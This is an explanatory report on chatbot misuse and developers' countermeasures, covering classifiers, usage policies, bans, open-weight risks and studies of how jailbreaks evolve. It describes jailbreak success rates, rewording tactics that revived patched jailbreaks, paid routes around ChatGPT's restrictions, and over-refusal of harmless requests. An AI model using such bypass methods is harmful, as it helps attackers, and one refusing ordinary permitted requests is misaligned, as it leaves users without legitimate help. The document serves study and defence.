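# Policy responses to chatbot misuse: developers' fixes, the spread of capabilities, regulation and continuing risk management

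## What chatbot misuse is and how a chatbot can be changed

Chatbot misuse is the deliberate use of an AI chatbot to cause harm or break the law. People have used chatbots to write malicious software, run scams, make sexualised images of real people and plan violence. Developers, the companies that train the models and usually offer them to the public, have responded by retraining models, adding filters, publishing rules and banning accounts. Governments followed with orders, lawsuits and laws. Critics say that fixing one product does little if people can get the same help from another. The strength of that criticism depends partly on what a developer can change in a chatbot, and how precisely.

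### Models, chatbots and misuse

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. It learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a large network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the model makes mistakes. These strengths are numbers called weights, which together hold what the model has learned. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers use a smaller set of chosen examples, and often people's ratings of the model's answers, to push the model towards replies that people judge helpful and harmless.

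A chatbot is a product that a company builds around one or more models. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. OpenAI can therefore change how ChatGPT behaves by altering a model or the other parts of the product.

Misuse involves a person who wants a harmful result. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, that is a malfunction, because nobody intended the harm. If a model breaks into a computer system during an ordinary task without being asked to, researchers call it misalignment, meaning that the model has used its abilities in a way that conflicts with human intentions. The distinction is harder to draw with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*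 (2026), AI did much of the work of scouting, breaking in and stealing data, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen. These operations still count as misuse because people chose the victims.

Intent is also the hardest thing for a developer to establish. A request to search a program for security flaws reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points) among the activities that differ from an attack only in who does them and with what authorisation. Users can say in a request who they are and what authorisation they have, but they can lie about both.

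### Where a developer can intervene

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with misuse. The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to remove harmful material from the training data before training begins. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's policy overview from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI removed sexual and violent content from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3. This method does not help with a model that has already been trained, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds that it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

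Most developers rely more heavily on training the model to refuse. They fine-tune it on examples of requests it should decline, and they may add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user usually does not see. Refusal training works on the content of the conversation, so it gives the model no way to check who is typing and usually no access to what the same person asked under another account. It is also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

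Because trained refusals fail in this way, developers add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. Its first version judged requests and answers separately. A later version reads the two together, which cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half, though it needed 50% more computing power until Anthropic found a more efficient arrangement. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Like the model it guards, a classifier judges text and cannot confirm a claim about the user's job, so Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block all penetration testing until it has better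 ways to limit access to people it can trust.

A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what users may not do with a model. It gives the developer grounds to warn, suspend or ban a user, but it does not block anything by itself, and enforcing it depends on someone detecting the breach. To detect breaches, the developer can look for patterns across an account's history, which a check on a single request cannot reveal.

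The number of bans is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but these can include users who broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported regions as well as those who misused the model. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. Only a few per cent of banned users appealed, so these figures do not give the true error rate. A ban also applies to an account, not a person. In one case Anthropic describes, a criminal group stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the model's servers. The group used the key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer's account.

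Identity checks address part of this gap. In April 2026 OpenAI began to focus less on restricting what its models can do in cybersecurity and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It released a variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses vetted users less often. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, and from 1 September 2026 they also need a hardware-backed passkey, a login tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and does not approve every request. With these checks the company knows who holds an account but not what that person will do later, so it has to keep monitoring after approval.

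The bluntest measure is to withdraw the model. Anthropic cut off public access to Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic later restored access. Withdrawal doesn't require judging individual requests, but it also takes the model away from every harmless user. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis by Ben Hayum, places withdrawal at the far end of a range of responses that starts with patching the jailbreak.

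### How a patch to a model differs from a software fix

A patch is a change a developer makes to one product to block a reported problem. The word comes from ordinary software, and it suggests a more precise fix than is possible with a model. Suppose a banking website lets anyone open another customer's statement by changing a number in the page's address. A programmer can find the place in the code where a check is missing, add the check there, and test that the site now blocks unauthorized access.

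A chatbot learns which requests to refuse from training examples, so a developer can't correct a forbidden answer by adding a missing line of code. CNAS describes the learned boundary between allowed and refused requests as an approximation that better data can improve, though no model generalises perfectly to requests that were not in its training data. A developer who learns of a bad answer typically adds examples of the problem and trains the model again. This also changes how the model responds to requests it treats as similar, and nobody can list those requests beforehand. The fix may be too narrow, so that a reworded request still succeeds, or too broad, so that the model refuses harmless questions worded like the forbidden one.

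Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 confirmed failures, 50 from each of eight freely downloadable models, in which the model had given usable help with a harmful request. They then tried four patching methods on four of the models. All four methods push the model's internal computations towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights. For each failure, they tested 19 harmful variants of the request and ten harmless requests that resembled it. Five of the harmless requests kept the structure of the original, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question.

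The bluntest method applies the same push to every prompt. On Google's small Gemma 4B model, it raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 18.2% to 87.1%, but the share of harmless neighbours that the model did not refuse fell from 98.8% to 28.4%. A more selective method raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 87.6% and kept non-refusal of harmless neighbours at 86.7%, so the damage depends a good deal on the quality of the patch. Routine testing can miss this damage. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one method lowered the score on a standard test of general knowledge by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless neighbours that the model did not refuse fell by 26.3 points.

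These were small models, and the harmless prompts were deliberately similar to forbidden ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a patched ChatGPT or Claude would refuse an ordinary user's request. They do show that a fix can block a reported problem but also change other behavior, so a developer has to test separately whether the problem is blocked and whether everything else still works as before.

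Developers can also update a chatbot's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it was more worried about helping someone make biological weapons than about annoying users. In the weeks before August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its staff rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on dangerous material. In the company's tests, the update cut biology-related diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. A classifier trained this way can still miss some dangerous requests, which is why users keep finding new ways past models that developers have already patched.

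### A worked example of false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests, misses five, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

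A classifier of this kind gives each request a score and blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. Tightening the classifier means lowering that threshold. The table compares the starting setting with a looser and a tighter one, again using invented rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each harmful one |
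|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | about 13 |
| Starting point (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | about 53 |
| Tighter (catches 99%, wrongly flags 2%) | 99 | 1 | about 20,000 | about 202 |

Moving from the looser setting to the starting point stops 15 more harmful requests, with about 270 additional false alarms for each one stopped. The next step stops only four more, with about 3,750 additional false alarms for each. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would probably not accept them to stop a scam email, but many would to stop a biological weapon. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in Fable 5's classifiers, which have a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably innocent.

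By the same arithmetic, if a developer banned everyone whom a classifier flagged once, it would act on around 53 innocent requests for every harmful one at the starting point. Bans therefore need further evidence, such as repeated flags on the same account. A 95% catch rate also stops fewer than 95% of ill-intentioned people, because they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly helps the attacker.

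Published results fall in a similar range. For the first generation of Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a search for thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under set limits. One limit was an extra 0.5% on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough. With the traffic in the example, that increase would mean about 3,800 harmless requests refused a day.

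Anthropic later reduced the refusal rate on harmless queries to 0.05%, or about 500 a day on the same traffic, by screening in two stages. A check that needs very little computing power runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. If the first stage passed on 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones, and the second blocked 96% of those harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, the system would still stop 95 harmful requests but only about 500 harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

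### Closed and open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on requests passing through the developer's computers. That is the case for a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service or its partners. When Anthropic retrains a classifier, the new version can apply to everyone who uses the service.

An open-weight model has publicly available trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter a copy. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Openness lets researchers study a model closely, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer gives up control over how copies are used and changed. Filters and system prompts are separate from the weights, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them. Refusal training is part of the weights,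 but others can remove it with further training. Clifford cites a study from the GPT-4 period that did this to various Llama models for under $200. The developer also cannot ban someone who runs the model at home or check their identity.

Hosting sites can take down a downloadable model, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still obtain copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Developers therefore have to build in protections before release. The same report cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI took related precautions with the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions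 it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. If that test missed something, OpenAI cannot correct the copies people have already downloaded.

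## 2020 to early 2023: the first reported cases and the developers' first fixes

### Two years of selling access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its first commercial language model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. GPT-3 was a forerunner of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the model closed so it could watch what customers did and change the rules as it went. It started with a private beta, open only to selected customers, because it could not anticipate everything people might do with the technology. It said it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

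OpenAI was most concerned about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Its staff had worked on the malicious use of AI since 2018, and its first guidelines and detection tools focused on misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, on malware. In March 2022 the company reviewed its experience in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). By then it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Their purposes ranged much more widely than influence operations, and included sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

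The only count in OpenAI's account is "hundreds", with no breakdown by type, so it's hard to know whether influence operations were uncommon or just harder to spot. Racist role-play is easy to recognise, but a few plausible political posts look much like ordinary marketing copy.

The early controls were mostly limits on who could use the model and how much. OpenAI reviewed customers' proposed uses and tested unfamiliar ones in pilots with a few customers. It also set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, and quotas on the total amount of text. The rate limits were meant to curb spam and misleading content, though customers also found them useful for controlling their bills.

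OpenAI also capped the length of each piece of text the model produced. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, and the company feared that a model could do that work for them. After a pilot of long-form writing, it concluded that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which a length cap does not prevent, might be the greater danger because they can amplify a misleading story or make it look popular.

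OpenAI admitted to other mistakes. It had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API in November 2021, as it grew more confident that it could detect misuse. It also published fuller content rules, which defined banned categories such as malware, spam, deception, self-harm and attempts to influence the political process. It banned all adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

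Customers still had to register their applications with OpenAI. One version of the form required a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Customers could launch as soon as they submitted it, provided they followed the policies and sent OpenAI an identifier for each of their users. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration as well. It expected a mix of automated and manual monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively "while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. Three weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public.

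### The Check Point cases

ChatGPT could write computer code as well as prose, and security researchers immediately wondered what criminals would do with it. In January 2023, the security company Check Point published *OPWNAI* (Check Point Research, 2023), which describes three cases that its analysts found on underground hacking forums in the last days of December 2022.

In one case, a forum user said he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions. He shared a program that searched a computer for 12 common types of file, copied them and sent them to a server. Check Point analysed the code and confirmed that it was a basic data stealer. The program didn't encrypt the stolen files, so other people might have been able to read them. The user had posted hacking tools before, and Check Point thought he wanted to show less skilled criminals what ChatGPT could do.

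In the second case, someone calling himself USDoD posted what he said was the first script he had written and confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. The script was a jumble of functions for encrypting, decrypting and signing files. All of them have legitimate uses, but Check Point warned that someone who fixed its errors could turn the script into ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. USDoD was already well known on the forum for selling stolen databases and access to companies' networks, though he did not seem to be a programmer.

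The third was a discussion of how to build a marketplace for illegal goods. The code its author posted looked up current cryptocurrency prices, a function that lawful online shops could also use.

Check Point Research called the tools "pretty basic" and said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite of criminals. It also said that some of the cases clearly showed that many of the criminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all. Three cases are weak evidence for that claim, and only USDoD's clearly fits it. Check Point did not identify any victim of the tools, and because it sells security products, it had a commercial reason to publicise a new threat. Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* reported Check Point's qualifications as well as its warning, and described the tools as low-level.

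### How much the cases showed

Security specialists raised doubts within days. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, said of the report in Schneier on Security's *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023) that he didn't know "how much of a thing this will end up being". He thought the code wasn't very good, but that it gave less skilled hackers new abilities. One of his readers, Stéphane Bortzmeyer, called the report a publicity attempt to profit from the interest in ChatGPT.

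Marcus Hutchins, a former malware developer who became famous in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware, raised the most detailed objections. In MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023), he dismissed the forum posts as "circular reporting". He argued that security firms had spent months promoting ChatGPT as a hacking tool, which led criminals to talk about it, and that people then cited this talk as proof that the firms had been right. The examples he had seen came from people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers showing off, and beginners asking why their code didn't work. He also pointed out that anyone who wanted malware could already find thousands of examples through Google or pay someone to write it.

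Hutchins told CyberScoop, for its article *Reality check*, that even with a decade's experience of writing malware he had needed three hours to get a working piece of code from ChatGPT. It could produce a file-encryption routine, but it generally failed when he tried to combine the parts of a larger program. Check Point's own researcher Sergey Shykevich agreed that attackers had to know and specify exactly what they wanted, and that a vague request for malware would not produce anything useful.

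These tests suggest that in early 2023 ChatGPT gave little uplift in writing malware, meaning it added little to what a person could already do with other tools. They are weaker evidence about other crimes. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CyberScoop he was worried that ChatGPT would guide more people towards the attack tools already available online. According to the same article, the intelligence firm Recorded Future searched criminal sites and private forums and found over 1,500 mentions of using ChatGPT to write malware or sample attack code. The firm expected the chatbot to help mainly spammers, scammers and other low-level offenders.

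Government specialists took a similar view. Singapore's cyber security agency, CSA (2023), said in February that the chatbot's basic scripts might not work on a given network, and that a hacker who knew the target would get much more out of it than a novice. In March David C and Paul J, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that the risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware was low. They were more concerned about convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, particularly from attackers who had technical skill but wrote poorly in their victims' language. They said an expert could still write complex malware faster from scratch than by correcting a model's mistakes, but that this would change as models improved.

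Evidence from the next year or so mostly supports the sceptics. CETaS's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), a briefing from a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reports no noticeable rise in detections of novel malware since GPT-4's release in March 2023. That doesn't rule out criminals using AI to write phishing emails or ordinary malware. The security firm Sophos looked at four criminal forums and found only about 100 posts on AI across two of them, compared with 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period, according to TechRadar's *AI and ChatGPT are scary, according to cybercriminals*. But these doubts were about the models of that time, and by 2026 Anthropic was reporting cyber operations in which AI did much of the work.

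### OpenAI's first changes to ChatGPT

ChatGPT already had some filters when Hutchins tested it. He could get around them, but in most cases he found the same material faster on Google. OpenAI said little in public about how it was dealing with the problem. Shortly after the launch, it did not answer CyberScoop's questions about cybersecurity. It had previously described ChatGPT as a research preview that it was constantly trying to improve to prevent abuse.

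By mid-February 2023, OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT so that it no longer responded to requests that specifically mentioned creating malware, or to requests for phishing emails that posed as a bank or another organisation, according to IT Section's *Cibercriminosos despistam as restrições do ChatGPT para criar malware* (2023), a Brazilian trade-press article that drew on Check Point's work. Such a rule is easiest to apply when users state their purpose, but someone who wants a phishing email can ask for a polite email about an overdue payment without mentioning phishing.

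Criminals could also get around ChatGPT's restrictions without rephrasing their requests. Rappler reported the same month that a seller on an underground forum was offering queries to an OpenAI model through a route that lacked them. The first 20 queries were free, and after that 100 cost $5.50. Check Point had published the finding on 7 February, and OpenAI did not immediately reply when the news site Ars Technica asked whether it knew about this. At that price, ChatGPT's restrictions were only a small obstacle to people who knew where to look, although they may still have deterred others. The gap was in OpenAI's own products, so the company could have closed it without outside help.

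### The safeguards on GPT-4

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had spent more than six months testing and adjusting. It described this work in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and the measures taken against them. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model behave harmfully, working partly with an early version that had few safeguards.

Tests of GPT-4 give a rough idea of how much a chatbot could help with misuse at that stage. GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Given background information on a target, it drafted realistic deceptive emails. In tests on weapons, experts asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI noted that information alone is not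 enough to make such a weapon, and that many of the model's answers were vague, impractical or wrong.

OpenAI first removed some erotic text from GPT-4's training data, then shaped the model's refusals mostly through fine-tuning. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and GPT-4 was trained to raise the score it gave. This made GPT-4 safer, but also too cautious about some innocent requests. OpenAI therefore had another copy of GPT-4 grade answers against written rules, labeling each as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe answer. Training then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. To help it tell the two apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and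 checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

In OpenAI's tests on prompts chosen for their difficulty, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the company's previous generation of models. OpenAI's internal tests of this kind used prompts designed to elicit a category of banned content, such as advice on breaking the law, and classifiers and human reviewers judged the answers.

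The 82% is a relative figure. If GPT-3.5 had given an improper answer to 50 of 100 such prompts, GPT-4 would have done so for nine. GPT-3.5 already had safeguards of its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new ones. OpenAI also built its tests around the kinds of content it was training the model to refuse, so the result is probably better than it would be for requests nobody had thought of. The figure is good evidence that GPT-4 refused plainly forbidden requests more reliably than GPT-3.5, but little evidence of how it would fare against a user who kept trying.

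OpenAI wrote that the model remained "quite brittle" after the main stage of fine-tuning and that further training against jailbreaks had not fully solved the problem. It had designed and tested the safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view. Fine-tuning had changed how the model behaved, but the ability to produce harmful content remained "latent". The company therefore also relied on classifiers and human reviewers to look for breaches of its rules. Users who repeatedly asked for forbidden content could be warned, temporarily suspended or, in severe cases, banned.

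### Usage policies become standard

To impose those penalties, developers needed published rules. In June 2022 the developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). It recommended that every provider publish usage guidelines prohibiting serious harm, such as spam and fraud, and build systems to enforce them with filters, rate limits, approval of applications and monitoring. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the effort.

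In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate policies on applications and content into one, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025). It revised them again in January 2024 and January 2025, and in October 2025 it adopted a single set for all its products. For most of this period, regulators held back and developers wrote such rules largely at their own discretion. Italy's order against ChatGPT in spring 2023 was an early exception, and it concerned personal data and children's access more than crime.

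By 2024 policies of this kind were common across the industry. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers of general-purpose models for text, images, audio and video. He went through each policy line by line, listed all 127 distinct uses that at least one policy prohibited, and recorded which policies named each use in nearly the same words.

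| Type of content | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Eating disorders | 4 |

Klyman suggests that some developers may care more about political and reputational risk than about harm or legal liability, since more of them name misinformation in their policies than child sexual abuse material. The counts are weak evidence for this, because all 30 policies forbid illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material whether or not a policy mentions it. A lot of misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to ban it has to say so. The ban on illegal content also covers many of the cases of fraud and malware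 that worried Check Point. Differences between policies matter more for lawful uses. For example, nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not.

The policies also varied widely in length. Anthropic's listed 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI's listed 46, and the one from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute listed six. Developers of open-weight models listed more bans on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20), even though they have much less power to enforce them. One possible reason is that a developer gives up little by listing a ban it can't enforce. Another is that many open-weight developers reuse standard licences with long lists of bans. The average also excludes open-weight developers that have no policy, which may help explain the gap.

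A developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see what people do with their copies. It may also be unable to sue them, because the licences depend on copyright and lawyers disagree about whether copyright applies to a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, but the public cannot. Klyman cites an earlier survey in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they explained enforcement actions to the users affected. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on generative AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether there were few violations, Google was not looking for them, or it dealt with them under other rules.

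Researchers could test enforcement by deliberately breaking the rules, but they risk losing their accounts. In another study that Klyman cites, none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. Developers have since published more information, including reports on particular cases of misuse and, in Anthropic's case, totals of bans and appeals. But the companies are still reporting on their own enforcement, and outsiders cannot count the violations they missed.

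## 2023 to early 2026: how long the fixes held

However, outsiders can check whether an old jailbreak still works on a newer model. Tests from 2023 to early 2026 suggest that developers became much better at blocking known jailbreaks, but that skilled testers kept finding new ones.

### Old jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The team grouped the jailbreaks into "communities" of similar prompts, then tested prompts from the 11 major communities and 129 prompts picked at random from the smaller ones.

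The test questions covered 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware and fraud to legal advice. The team asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, each question with and without a jailbreak, and measured how often it answered. The team repeated the test on the versions dated 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

| Share of forbidden questions answered | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|
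| Asked plainly | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| With a jailbreak from a major family (average) | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| With the most successful jailbreaks from major families | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| With a jailbreak from a smaller family (average) | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| With the most successful jailbreaks from smaller families | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

The first row is high because GPT-3.5 usually answered questions about law, money and political lobbying, even though the policy restricted them. But the March version answered only 5% of questions about illegal activity when they were asked plainly, and 52% on average when a jailbreak prompt was added.

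The jailbreaks' success rates barely changed between March and June. By November, about 71% of the jailbreaks from major families worked less than 10% of the time. Three jailbreaks from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, so the fix had covered well-known prompts better than obscure ones.

The November version also refused harmless questions that came with a blocked jailbreak, such as what 1 + 1 equals. It was no better than before at refusing forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak, and was about four times as likely to answer these as forbidden questions with a well-known jailbreak attached. The model, or a filter in front of it, had more likely learned to recognise the wording of popular jailbreaks than to recognise harm better. Better recognition of harm should have led it to refuse more of the forbidden questions asked alone and to answer the sum. Shen and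 colleagues suspected a safeguard that OpenAI had not disclosed, but they could not see where it was.

This kind of fix is weak against anyone willing to edit a prompt. When the team reworded the blocked jailbreaks, their average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the rewording method. The most successful reworded prompts reached 86%. The team usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt. The averages were still well below March's 69%, so OpenAI had made jailbreaking harder even for people who edited their prompts.

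The fix was also slow to arrive. Five jailbreaks worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. The test was run on only three dates, so it can't show when between June and November OpenAI made the change. It also used a fixed collection of prompts, so it doesn't measure how quickly people replaced the ones that had stopped working, though 28 user accounts kept revising their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

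Adding a separate filter did not help much in 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 by nine percentage points, and two filters from other organisations lowered it by three points or less.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Retraining a large model takes a lot of time and money, so its refusals can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A developer can update a small, separate detector much more often. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast such a detector loses accuracy and how much of that loss regular retraining can prevent.

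The researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from the collection by Shen's team, after the researchers checked them by hand and removed many prompts unsuited to general use. The other 3,000 simulated what people might have used each day. To build this set, the researchers took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on them and drew ten a day at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing support. They then added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

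The detector was a small language model trained on human-labelled data from the first month. When it was left unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers then compared it with a detector they retrained every week, setting both to flag one in every 1,000 harmless prompts. Over the whole period, the unchanged detector missed roughly 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%.

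Retraining took little human labour. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as using correct labels for everything, because popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of the new ones. However, the method needed enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of such data and monthly retraining, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, practically the same as one that was never retrained.

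The test conditions favoured the defender. Most of the jailbreaks in the data repeat the same 76 texts, so a detector that has learned their wording will do well. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or change their prompts to avoid it. When they tried two types of automatically generated attack absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

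They therefore built a second system that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If a conversation ends in a harmful answer, this system checks whether the same prompt also gets a model to answer other forbidden questions. It caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks. But on the main dataset it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the false-alarm rate in the retraining test. The researchers thought it was better suited to alerting human analysts, who could add any new type of attack to the detector's training data.

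### Fixes from one example

A developer often learns about a new jailbreak from a single report. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic staff, looked for ways to block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one or a few examples.

The researchers took six types of jailbreak and gave each defence a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each type, and the defences learned from the enlarged set. The researchers tested the defences on new attacks of the same types and on altered versions the defences had not seen. They averaged the results over GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

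The best of the five methods retrained a filter that checks requests before they reach the model. After the filter had seen one example of each type of attack, attacks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered ones less than 1/15 as often. If half of all attempts had worked at first, about one in 500 of the familiar attacks and one in 30 of the altered ones would still work. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Without them, 12% of attacks across the two groups succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

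One of the other methods searched requests for fixed patterns of text. It worked well against familiar attacks but lost more of its effectiveness against altered ones, which fits what happened to GPT-3.5 in 2023. A patch seems to last longer when the developer trains it on many variations of the attack.

The best method only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, but the researchers had drawn harmless training examples from the same collection of conversations that they used to measure refusals, so a developer might see more false alarms with its own users. They had also written the altered attacks themselves and did not let anyone study the new filter and respond. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might be able to design attacks that evade it. The method also can't start until somebody has noticed the jailbreak.

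### The best-defended models

By 2025 several developers had added more layers of safeguards, particularly against requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacks these safeguards with the developers' cooperation. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

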